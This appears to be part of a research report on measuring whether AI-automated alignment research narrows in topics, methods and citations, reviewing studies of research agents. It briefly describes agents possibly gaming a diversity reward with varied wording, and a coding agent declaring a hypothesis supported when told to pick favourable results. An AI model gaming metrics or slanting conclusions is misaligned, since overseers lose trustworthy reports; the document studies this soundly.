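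All distance measures also share the faults of the embedding, which reflects the similarity of texts rather than of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that cosine similarity was higher for a pair of responses with the same idea than for a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In alignment research, two papers on deception may use the same vocabulary but make opposite assumptions about what deception is, and an embedding could place them close together.

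### AI research agents and human papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used mean pairwise distance on a large scale. They grouped papers from 12 fields into 155 research areas by shared references. In each run, an agent received the titles and abstracts of five papers from one area and had to propose a research idea.

Tang and Yang used five agent frameworks to generate research ideas, the simplest of which was a single prompt. AI Scientist revises its own idea over several rounds, and ResearchAgent plans the problem, method and experiment in stages. Agent Laboratory simulates a discussion between a postdoc and a PhD student, and Co-Scientist runs a tournament between competing hypotheses. All five included an instruction to be novel, and all except the single prompt could search for more literature. Combined with five language models, the frameworks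 produced 219,655 usable ideas.

AI proposals and human papers differ in style, which could distort the comparison. Tang and Yang therefore had a language model extract the research question and method from every document, and embedded only those. Within a research area, the mean distance between AI ideas was 0.554, compared with 0.599 between human papers. The gap appeared with every framework and every model. Ideas from different frameworks were 0.572 apart on average, and ideas from different models 0.570, so mixing sources did little to close the gap.

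The AI ideas also stayed closer to their starting point. Their average distance from the centre of the five starting papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. Part of this difference comes from the study's design, because an agent was given all five papers and told to build on them, whereas a human author may have cited one of them in passing. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords that were most common in their field the following year, compared with 36.5% for the later human papers.

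Ideas can be far from earlier work and still lack variety. Of the five frameworks, Agent Laboratory, whose prompts require ideas unlike anything seen before, moved furthest from the starting papers (0.382) but had the lowest breadth (0.541). Its ideas seem to have moved away from the literature in similar directions.

The most useful result for a topic indicator is that only 10.5% of the ideas contained a research question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. When three language models judged the same ideas independently, all three agreed on 74.0% of the labels for questions and 77.6% of the labels for methods. The 10.5% is therefore rough, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Tang and Yang give no matching figures for human papers, and plenty of human research also applies a new method to an old question. Still, an indicator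 that embeds questions and methods together, as their measure of breadth does, could show healthy variety while the questions hardly change.

### How much a 7.5% gap means

The value of 0.554 is 7.5% lower than 0.599. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.042 to 0.049. It is harder to say whether the difference is large, because cosine distance has no natural unit.

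A percentage fall in mean distance can't be translated into a number of lost topics unless the organizers know how the score responds to changes in the mix of submissions. In the hypothetical programme, suppose two submissions from the same school are 0.3 apart on average, and two from different schools are 0.7 apart. With the initial 40, 30, 20 and 10 submissions, the mean distance is 0.58. A 7.5% fall would then mean iterative alignment had grown from 40 submissions to about 59. But if the embedding separates schools less sharply, with distances of 0.5 and 0.62, the same fall would mean it had grown to about 81. The organizers could measure how the score responds by mixing old submissions in known proportions and recording the result.

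In 11 of the 12 fields, AI ideas were less spread out than human papers, by 0.023 to 0.047. In mathematics they were 0.008 more spread out, which is not statistically significant, though they still stayed closer to their starting papers than later human work did. Tang and Yang do not explain the exception. Agents may range as widely as people in mathematics, or the embedding model may distinguish poorly between mathematical texts. Agent foundations is the school of alignment research whose work looks most like mathematics, so a warning threshold set using other schools' papers might not suit it.

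The choice of models also limits what the study can show about current agents. Four fairly small open models, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, accounted for 99% of the runs. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had only 2,400 runs, all based on papers from a single year. Its ideas were the most concentrated of all, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers, so the study shows no sign that more capable models explore more widely. But one model tested on one year's papers is weak evidence, and laboratories have since released much stronger models.

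### The dispute over baselines

The best-known claim about AI homogeneity comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which, unlike Tang and Yang's study, had no human baseline. Jiang and colleagues gave dozens of language models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues warned that long exposure to such uniform output could homogenize human thought.

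Jiang and colleagues used pairs of responses to unrelated requests as their baseline, which have a similarity of about 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this baseline is far too low, because two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, whatever ideas they contain. A fairer baseline is pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues built this baseline from Jiang and colleagues' data. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model sorted the responses by idea and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Much of the apparent convergence therefore comes from answering the same request.

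Some convergence remains under the stricter test. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how they were sorted. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the share among all pairs from the same request was 61.2%, two to three times as high. The labels also confirm that the responses were concentrated, since 90.2% of the original models' metaphors about time mentioned a river. But the original description of two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers, does not hold, because weaving appeared in only 3.3%. In a version revised in October 2026, Jiang and colleagues refer instead to two visually prominent regions and acknowledge that random pairs are not a matched baseline.

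Neither side has a human baseline. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might choose it as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some responses from crowdworkers but excluded them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

The lack of a baseline also affects a second result. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 responses from 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar, and found that they came from about 8 different models on average. If each model wrote in its own distinct way, the average would be 1. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 responses drawn at random would come from about 22 models. It is hard to call 8 high or low without knowing the equivalent figure for 25 independent human writers.

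Researchers who directly compared AI and human ideas have usually found the AI ideas less varied. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reanalysed five datasets, including business ideas and unusual uses for everyday objects. The AI pool was less diverse in all five, but the gap ranged from 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. That range is too wide for the organizers to use a typical gap from other fields, so they would have to measure their own. The AI ideas also came from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old.

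Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models for hypotheses extending recent papers in materials science and biology. They computed an effective number of hypotheses from the similarities between the texts. On the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model had an effective number of 2.9, and one hypothesis from each of ten models had 3.6. Ten hypotheses about different papers scored 6.5, so switching from one model to ten closed only about a fifth of the gap. But hypotheses about different papers are bound to differ, which makes this an easy baseline of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues criticize. Ten scientists who had all read the same paper might also score well below 6.5. Still, the programme may gain less variety from buying agents from several companies than the number of suppliers would imply.

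### Higher scores without new ideas

A diversity score can also rise when the range of ideas has barely changed. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the request for a metaphor in five ways. In the most effective version, the model had to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Averaged over twelve subjects, the effective rank of the pooled responses rose from 43.7 to 120.2, and Rao's quadratic entropy rose by 30%. But when they had a language model sort a sample of the responses by core idea, the effective number of ideas went from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not a statistically significant change.

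Effective rank nearly tripled in the test while the count of ideas rose by about a fifth at most, so a rise in effective rank alone is poor evidence that a field has broadened. The test does not rule out new ideas, however. The most common idea fell from 48% to 34% of the responses that the labeller could classify, and the share it could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to about 40%. Because the labeller kept only ideas that occurred at least ten times in a sample of 100, many rare new ideas would look the same as odd wording.

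Measures based on distance can even give nonsense a high score. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, built a tool that steers a model away from its usual answers, and it raised output diversity by 85–167%. Without the tool's controls for keeping text readable, perplexity (how improbable a text is under a language model) rose from about 23 to about 54,000, and the output became incoherent.

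Varied wording can raise effective rank even when the topics stay the same, which is a particular danger in a programme that trains its agents. If the organizers noticed a fall in effective rank and added it to the reward, the agents could learn to describe the same few projects in more varied language. The score would then recover while the research stayed as narrow as before. Extracting the research question first, as Tang and Yang do, removes some of this effect. It is also safer to keep the indicator out of training altogether.

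### A topic indicator for alignment research

A topic indicator for the programme would need a matched human baseline. The organizers could give human researchers from each school the same starting papers and instructions as the agents, and compare the two sets of proposals with the same measure. They would have to make sure people wrote the human proposals themselves, a problem illustrated by the crowdworker responses that Schaeffer and colleagues discarded. Proposals from before AI writing tools became common would avoid that problem, but their topics would be dated. Human researchers may also narrow over time if they read mostly AI-produced work, so the organizers should keep the first set of human proposals as a fixed reference point.

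The organizers should label each submission's research question separately from its method, because new methods can otherwise hide a shrinking set of questions. They should also keep the same labels, labelling model and embedding model over time. If they have to replace a model, they can run the new one on all the old submissions, so that a change of model does not look like a change in the field.

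Samples have to be the same size, because larger ones contain more topics. If a field has 50 equally common topics, a random sample of 25 submissions will include about 20 of them on average, and a sample of 100 about 43. On Tang and Yang's keyword measure, human papers covered 39.1% of the next year's keywords in the comparisons with three of the open models, but only 14.2% in the much smaller comparison with GPT-5.4, probably because a smaller pool contains fewer keywords. A programme that grows from 100 submissions a month to 1,000 should therefore draw 100 at random each month before counting topics. Mean pairwise distance is less sensitive to sample size, since its expected value doesn't depend on it, but effective rank can never exceed the number of submissions minus one.

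Finally, the organizers need a rule for adding new topics. A closed list would push an original line of work into an old category or "other", while a list that grows with every new phrase would make the field look ever more diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a workable model. Their labeller could add labels at any time but could not rename or merge them while reading. A separate review then merged labels that meant the same thing, with a written reason for each merge, which reduced 42 labels to 37. When a fresh reader labelled 100 random responses without seeing the list, its main label always matched one of the response's existing labels. The method's weakness is that an early mistake affects all later labels.

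In alignment research, the organizers might add a topic once five submissions address a question that no existing label covers and two labellers independently agree that it is new. They would then check older submissions for the new topic. Publishing the effective number of topics for both the original and extended lists would make a decline easier to interpret. If only the figure for the original list falls, the agents are probably moving on to new questions. If both figures fall by more than the human baseline does, the range of questions is shrinking.

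## How can a narrowing of research methods be measured?

Researchers can keep asking varied questions but answer them all with the same method. This matters for safety because studies that share a method can share its errors. Methods can also vary while the questions stay the same, as in Tang and Yang's sample, so the organizers of the hypothetical programme need to measure the two separately. An experiment at Anthropic provides direct evidence on methods in automated alignment research. Researchers sorted ideas from a team of agents into method families and tracked the entropy of the distribution across families. This measure showed a clear narrowing, but it depends heavily on the size of the team and the list of families. Evidence conflicts on whether more varied methods produce better results.

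### Nine agents on one problem

Wen and colleagues gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels examples, getting some of them wrong, and the agents look for the best way to train a stronger model without the correct labels. In the main experiment, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

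$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy on test questions, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, then the score is 0.75.

Wen and colleagues ran two teams, one directed and one undirected, each made up of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked in parallel, shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. Each agent in the directed team received a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The undirected agents received no separate directions and soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The directed agents continued to try a wider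 range of approaches, improved faster and finished higher, with a score of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. Two human researchers who spent a week tuning four known methods had reached 0.23. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, the undirected team still reached almost three times the human score.

The shared forum is probably not the only cause of the narrowing, because Claude seems to favour certain methods even when it has no results from other agents to copy. In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, and that pool was also skewed towards directions such as self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it.

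### Entropy across the team

To track variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude assign each idea to one of eleven families: self-training, ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curricula, model internals, evolutionary methods and "other". At each step, they computed the entropy of the families the active agents were working in. They measured entropy in bits, so the effective number of families is $2^H$ instead of $e^H$.

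Nine agents can occupy at most nine families, so the entropy cannot exceed $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. If six agents work in one family and three work alone in others, the six together contribute $\frac{6}{9}\log_2\frac{9}{6} = 0.39$ bits and each of the other three contributes $\frac{1}{9}\log_2 9 = 0.35$ bits. The total is 1.45 bits, which corresponds to an effective number of 2.7 families.

| Agents in each family | Entropy (bits) | Effective number |
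|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.17 | 9 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.88 | 3.7 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1 | 1.45 | 2.7 |
| 6, 3 | 0.92 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 |

With so few agents, one agent's decision changes the indicator a lot. If one of the six agents in the third row tries a new family, the effective number rises from 2.7 to 3.7. Reporting a few simpler figures alongside the entropy makes such changes easier to interpret. *REI* (2026), which trains a model to propose improvements to a machine-learning codebase, tracks the entropy, the share of the most common family and the number of families. From the third row to the fourth, the largest family's share stays the same, but the number of families falls from four to two.

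A full 3.17 bits is also too high a baseline, because if nine agents each picked one of the eleven families at random, some would coincide, and the entropy would average about 2.5 bits. Six or more would land in the same family only about once in 2,400 tries, so random choice would not explain a distribution like the one in the third row. But researchers should not be expected to choose evenly among the families, because some are better known or more promising than others. The fair comparison is with nine human researchers working on the same problem, which Wen and colleagues did not have, since their human baseline covers only the score and not the variety of ideas.

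The maximum possible entropy can also fall during a run, because some agents stop before others. Wen and colleagues dropped the late steps at which fewer than five agents remained. Five agents in five different families have an entropy of 2.32 bits, which is 0.85 bits below the maximum for nine agents, so the measure can drop by that much merely because four agents have finished. Wen and colleagues printed the number of active agents on their graph, which lets readers check for this. The organizers could avoid the problem by calculating entropy from the same number of randomly drawn agents at every step.

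Wen and colleagues put a range around each value by resampling the agents as if each had made its choices independently, but the agents read one another's findings. For the same reason, *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which measures the variety of research proposals, treats each proposal as the product of a group's shared history. Resampling itself also lowers the entropy, because it picks some agents more than once and leaves others out. If all nine agents worked in different families, the resampled teams would average only 2.4 bits. Most importantly, with only one team per condition, the study cannot show how much a second team with the same instructions would have differed.

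### What counts as a different method

Claude supplied both the ideas and the labels, so the labels may reflect the agents' own biases about which differences matter. Claude might overstate diversity by treating small variations on the method it proposes most often as separate families, or understate it by filing an unfamiliar idea under a familiar name. To check this, a model from another company and a human expert could each label a sample of the ideas. A low kappa between their labels and Claude's would mean that the entropy depends on the labeller.

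Some ideas fit several categories, so even a perfect labeller would struggle to choose one. One of the directed team's best methods, with a score of 0.93, finds a direction in the strong model's internal activity that seems to track the truth. It uses that direction to decide how much to trust each label, refines the model with an evolutionary search and combines 16 trained copies. The method could belong under model internals, confidence weighting, evolutionary methods or ensembles, but it is assigned only one category. As agents combine more techniques, the entropy may come to depend on which technique the labeller considers most important.

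A family label can also hide differences that matter. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the full paper on their study of ten faults, compares the best human idea for reducing deception with the best agent idea. Both train the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. The human idea concentrates on prompts where the model gives in to pressure. The agent's idea pairs true and false statements in otherwise identical prompts, so the model has to respond to whether the statement is true. Most lists would put both ideas in one family. The overlap is also slight evidence that humans and agents may converge for the same reasons, such as a shared literature.

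The same study shows how much the result depends on the list of families used. When Chen and colleagues sorted 1,601 proposed methods by main training technique, one technique dominated for each fault. On power seeking, for example, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. That gives an effective number of about 1.2 if the other 5% count as one family. They also sorted the ideas from the ten main runs into seven to ten families specific to each fault, and measured evenness, which is the entropy divided by its maximum. Average evenness stayed near 0.5 throughout the runs. With eight families, that is 1.5 bits, or an effective number of 2.8. An organizer who saw only the results by training technique would be much more worried than one who saw only the results by specific family.

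Pooling different problems can also hide narrowing. Across all ten faults, 56% of the methods mainly used supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), 28% used preference optimization and 14% used self-distillation. If the remaining 2% count as one family, the effective number is 2.8, more than twice the figure for power seeking alone. The pool looks varied partly because different techniques dominate different faults, so the organizers should compute the indicator for each research problem before averaging.

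Chen and colleagues measured entropy over a sliding window of 41 consecutive ideas, whereas Wen and colleagues compared what the agents were doing at the same step. These measures can give completely different results. Suppose nine agents all work in the same family and move together through five families in turn. The entropy at each step is always 0, but a window covering all five families gives 2.32 bits. The sliding window shows whether the team eventually tries different methods. Comparing agents at the same step is closer to what a safety assessment needs, because it shows whether they are working independently.

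Entropy also doesn't show which family is most common. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization around the middle of the run, when preference optimization began to perform better. Entropy could be equally low before and after such a switch, even though the switch shows that the team was not locked into one family. A monthly report should therefore give the dominant family's name as well as its share.

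*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) groups proposals by their wording rather than by a fixed list. A proposal joins the nearest existing group if its cosine similarity to that group is at least 0.30, and otherwise starts a new one. The group sizes are then used to calculate an effective number of proposals. This approach can detect a method that nobody anticipated, but it may also count two descriptions of the same method as different ideas, and the result depends on the threshold.

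### Do different models bring different methods?

If the organizers used agents from several companies, the range of methods could widen only slightly. Bisht and colleagues found that using ten models instead of one raised the effective number from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

However, these figures come from the similarity of texts, so they are not counts of distinct methods. In materials science, two hypotheses from the same model about the same paper had an average similarity of 0.72. If every pair of texts were that similar, ten hypotheses with ten different ideas would have an effective number of only about 3.1. The figures are still useful for comparing one model with ten, but an effective number of 3.6 here isn't comparable to 3.6 method families in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

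In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) recorded methods in more detail and found more variety. They ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each. Every run tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. The researchers recorded 174 yes-or-no choices for each statistical model the agents fitted, such as whether it included a particular country or used a particular estimation method. Recording these choices separately avoids forcing a complicated method into one family.

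They compared the statistical models by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of choices two models share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one model makes ten choices, another makes eight, and six are the same, the similarity is $6/12 = 0.5$. A score of 1 means the choices are identical.

| Pair of statistical models | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Two from Codex | 0.70 |
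| Two from Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Two from human teams | about 0.45 |
| One from Codex, one from Claude Code | 0.55 |
| One from Codex, one from a human team | 0.45 |
| One from Claude Code, one from a human team | 0.38 |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the methodological diversity of human teams and that Claude Code exceeded it. The number of statistical models supports this, averaging 15.9 per human team, 17.9 per Codex run and 52.9 per Claude Code run. The similarity between models supports a more modest conclusion, because Claude Code's models were about as varied as the human ones and Codex's were much more alike. Many of Claude Code's extra models were also checks on a preferred analysis, which is useful but not the same as independent teams choosing different approaches.

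Both agents chose a narrower range of countries than the human teams did. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs. But Claude Code's main analyses usually included two measures of immigration together, which none of the 342 sampled human models did. An overall diversity score would average these opposite changes, so the organizers should also track the few choices that matter most to the conclusion.

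The agents' working conditions may explain the contrast with Wen and colleagues' undirected team. Alizadeh and colleagues' runs were independent, with no memory of earlier runs and no score to show which method was winning, whereas Wen and colleagues' agents shared findings and competed on a score. The social-science result comes from one question and two agents, so it cannot establish that independent agents are generally diverse.

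Using varied methods did not prevent a slanted instruction from changing the agents' conclusions. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to pick the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs instead of 2. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. If every agent in a programme received a similarly slanted instruction, the method indicator could show no narrowing while the agents all reached the same unsupported conclusion. The organizers would need to track the conclusions separately and require each agent to commit to a decision rule before it sees its results.

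### Whether variety pays

Wen and colleagues' directed team did better than the undirected one, and some other work has found similar results. *FML-bench* (2025) tests agents on machine-learning research. Among agents using the same underlying model, those that explored more widely tended to get better results. When the same agent ran on different models, variety was not decisive, probably because models also differ in how well they reason and write code.

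Chen and colleagues found no such benefit. They found that 30 teams that each started from an experienced human researcher's idea performed about as well as 30 teams that chose their own direction. In a separate test on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of five-agent team, with seven runs of each. In the first kind, each agent started from a different human idea; in the second, all five shared one; and in the third, they had none. The three kinds performed similarly, though the teams with no human ideas did slightly better.

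This is weaker evidence against variety than it seems, because the variety Chen and colleagues tested was brief. Measured over windows of eleven methods, entropy started at 1.9 bits in the teams with five ideas and at 1.5 bits in those with one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly what ten methods in one family and one in another would give. Wen and colleagues' directed agents, by contrast, stayed spread out. The starting points also differed, since the human ideas were detailed proposals and Wen and colleagues' directions were vague. On the other hand, seven runs per condition are much better evidence than one, and the advantage of Wen and colleagues' directed team could be partly luck.

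Chen and colleagues also report that breadth of exploration did not correlate with performance, because breadth stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while scores rose. This is weak evidence about the value of breadth, because their graphs track the best score so far, which can never fall and would rise during almost any search.

Restricting the agents' methods gives a more direct indication. On sycophancy, unrestricted agents closed 26.4% of the gap to a perfect score. When Chen and colleagues allowed only supervised fine-tuning, but let the agents build their training data freely, the best result was 4.5%. Also allowing a form of self-distillation raised it to 18.7%. These are single runs on one fault, but they suggest that a team confined to the wrong family of methods could miss most of the available improvement, however many ideas it tried. They do not show that a team needs many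 families once it has found a good one.

Requiring novelty had mixed results. Chen and colleagues ran two more searches in which agents could test a method only if another model rated it surprising enough. On power seeking, the winning method matched the one from the ordinary search on the benchmarks and did much better in a separate audit using simulated conversations. On sycophancy, the winning method scored higher on the benchmarks but worse in the audit. Novel methods are therefore not necessarily better, and benchmarks may not show whether they are.

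A competition for the highest score also doesn't reward keeping a backup method. When Wen and colleagues applied two of their agents' best ideas to new tasks, one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much weaker there. A team that had converged on the second idea would have had no warning of this problem from the original task, and no other method to try.

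## Does citation concentration show that a field is narrowing?

Citations record which earlier work researchers say they build on. If alignment research were settling on one framework, a growing share of its citations might go to the few papers that set it out. But concentration is a poor warning sign by itself. It also changes with the number of papers and the length of their reference lists, and researchers who all cite the same famous paper may still disagree about everything else. Most of the evidence comes from other sciences, where citations are more concentrated in large fields and among scientists who use AI, for reasons that are hard to separate.

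### Three measures

Suppose the 100 submissions from one month of the hypothetical programme have collected 200 citations a year later. One has 40 citations, nine have 10 each, twenty have 2 each, thirty have 1 each and forty have none.

The simplest measure is the share of citations held by the top 1% of papers. Here that is one paper with 40 of the 200 citations, or 20%. The Herfindahl index adds up the squares of every paper's share. If paper $i$ has $c_i$ of the $C$ citations, then

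$$HHI = \sum_i \left(\frac{c_i}{C}\right)^2$$

In the example this is $0.2^2 + 9 \times 0.05^2 + 20 \times 0.01^2 + 30 \times 0.005^2 = 0.065$. Its inverse, about 15, is a version of the effective number that gives extra weight to the largest shares. By this measure, the citations are as concentrated as if about 15 papers shared them equally.

For the Gini coefficient, analysts rank the papers from least to most cited. If $L(x)$ is the share of citations that goes to the bottom fraction $x$ of papers, then

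$$G = 1 - 2\int_0^1 L(x)\,dx$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 if one paper in a large pool has them all. In the example, the bottom 40% of papers have no citations, the bottom 70% have 15% of the citations, the bottom 90% have 35% and the bottom 99% have 80%. The area under the curve through these points is 0.133, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2 × 0.133, or 0.73.

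### Changes that have nothing to do with taste

| Pool | Gini | Herfindahl | Top 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 papers | 0.73 | 0.065 | 20% |
| 100 uncited papers added | 0.87 | 0.065 | 25% |
| Twice as many papers and citations, in the same pattern | 0.73 | 0.033 | 20% |
| One citation added to each uncited paper | 0.51 | 0.046 | 17% |

In the second row, agents submit another hundred papers and nobody cites them. Readers' views haven't changed, but the Gini coefficient rises sharply and the top 1% now includes two papers instead of one. In the third row, the field doubles in size and the Herfindahl index halves.

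The Gini coefficient is especially sensitive to uncited papers. If they make up a share $u$ of the pool, and $G_c$ is the coefficient among the cited papers, then $G = u + (1-u)G_c$. In the original pool, $G_c$ is only 0.56. *Stakes are higher, risk is lower* (2018) found that journals' Gini coefficients correlated at 0.71 to 0.94 with their share of uncited papers, depending on the discipline.

Including or excluding uncited papers can even reverse a historical trend in citation concentration. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, studied a fixed set of journals from 1980 to 2020. With uncited papers included, the Gini coefficient fell by 5–8%. When they instead looked at the references made each year and excluded uncited papers, it rose by 4–7%. The top 1% of papers received about 10% of citations throughout.

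Kozlowski and colleagues prefer the first method and conclude that citations have become more scattered. Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, attribute most of the recent decline in measured inequality to changes in the total numbers of papers and citations. They simulated a literature in which 1% of papers were superstars, 9% stars, 20% solid and 70% weak, with each paper four times as likely to attract a citation as one in the next group down. They kept these odds constant while the totals grew as they had in reality. The simulated Gini coefficient still fell, because citations grew faster than papers and fewer papers went uncited. After correcting for this effect, they found that inequality had been roughly stable.

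The organizers could run the same kind of simulation with their own monthly totals and use the result as the baseline. Without that baseline, a rise or fall in any of the three measures is very hard to interpret.

### Large fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that publishing too many papers can entrench old ideas, because overloaded readers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, and because too many new ideas compete for any one of them to get enough attention. This is worrying for a field in which agents can produce thousands of papers.

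To test the argument, Chu and Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, published from 1960 to 2014. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, and the less-cited half's share had fallen from 43.7% to just over 20%. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers was also more stable in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those with 100,000.

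These concentration figures seem to leave out uncited papers, since the bottom half could hardly hold 43.7% of citations otherwise. Leaving them out produced a rising trend in Kozlowski and colleagues' data. This problem affects the stability of the top 50 less, but that stability may partly be a statistical effect of field size. In a small field, the fiftieth paper might get only a few citations a year, so one or two more could reorder the list.

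Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out other causes, such as fields settling on a productive set of ideas as they mature. But field size still mattered after they accounted for time. Veteran researchers also cited the standard works more often as their fields grew, so newcomers are not the whole explanation.

A field can keep the same top-cited papers without stagnating, however. Chu and Evans point out that the most-cited molecular biology article every year since 1982 has been a 1976 paper on a method for measuring protein. Biologists who share that method can still ask entirely different questions. The equivalent in alignment research might be a popular benchmark. Its citation count would show how many papers shared its flaws, but would reveal little about whether the schools were converging.

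### Scientists who use AI

The best-known evidence that AI narrows science is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later accepted. The study used a language model to search the titles and abstracts of 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025 for signs that the research had used AI. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75%. Most of the period predates chatbots, so "AI" here mainly means older kinds of machine learning.

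Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. To measure topical spread, Hao and colleagues drew equal-sized batches of AI and non-AI papers, embedded them and measured the "diameter" of each batch. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Citations to AI papers were also more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 against 0.690 for non-AI papers.

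Another measure, follow-on engagement, is how often papers that cite the same work also cite each other. It was 22% lower for work that followed AI papers. This produces a star-shaped pattern, in which many papers cite a famous one but few cite one another. In a sample of 590 million pairs of papers with a shared reference, one paper cited the other in about 9% of pairs. The most similar pairs without a direct citation were much closer in content than the most similar pairs with one, which suggests that some groups were doing overlapping work without knowing it.

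The 4.63% figure compares the range of topics in AI papers with the range in non-AI papers. Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, but they did not observe science as a whole contracting by that amount. AI papers could cover less ground than other papers and still add new topics. Hao and colleagues also found that the papers citing a given AI paper were 3.46% more spread out than those citing a non-AI paper.

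The comparison also cannot establish that AI caused the difference. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was more common where data were abundant, and abundant data might attract many researchers even without AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI adoption with greater novelty and more citations, though the results depend on how researchers use it. Greater novelty is compatible with concentration, since each paper can be novel even if the papers as a group concentrate in the same areas.

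Hao and colleagues' sample does not include computer science, where most alignment papers would fall. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers it in a study of 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers became steadily more alike in vocabulary over the decade, but the trend began well before ChatGPT and may have slowed slightly since 2021. A before-and-after comparison of alignment research could easily make agents appear responsible for a narrowing that was already under way.

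The programme's organizers could get stronger evidence than any of these studies provides by randomly choosing which research groups receive agents first, then comparing what the groups cite.

### What language models cite

Language models can favor highly cited papers more than human authors do. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) hid the references in the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to fill them in from memory. About 64% of its suggestions were real papers, and these had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the references the human authors had chosen.

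Famous papers are easier for a model to reproduce correctly, so checking only the suggested references that exist could exaggerate its preference for highly cited work. A larger study, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), addressed this by comparing GPT-4o's existing references for each paper with an equal number of the most-cited human references, and the gap remained. Across 10,000 papers from many fields, more than 60% of the existing references GPT-4o suggested were among the top 1% most cited for their field and year, over twice the human rate.

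In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test on 1,746 papers from language-technology conferences held in 2025. They removed each sentence containing a citation and had six models, including GPT-5.1, write a replacement and choose what to cite. The papers the models chose were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as those the humans chose. The gap was much smaller when a citation disputed earlier work or contrasted with it, and for some models it disappeared.

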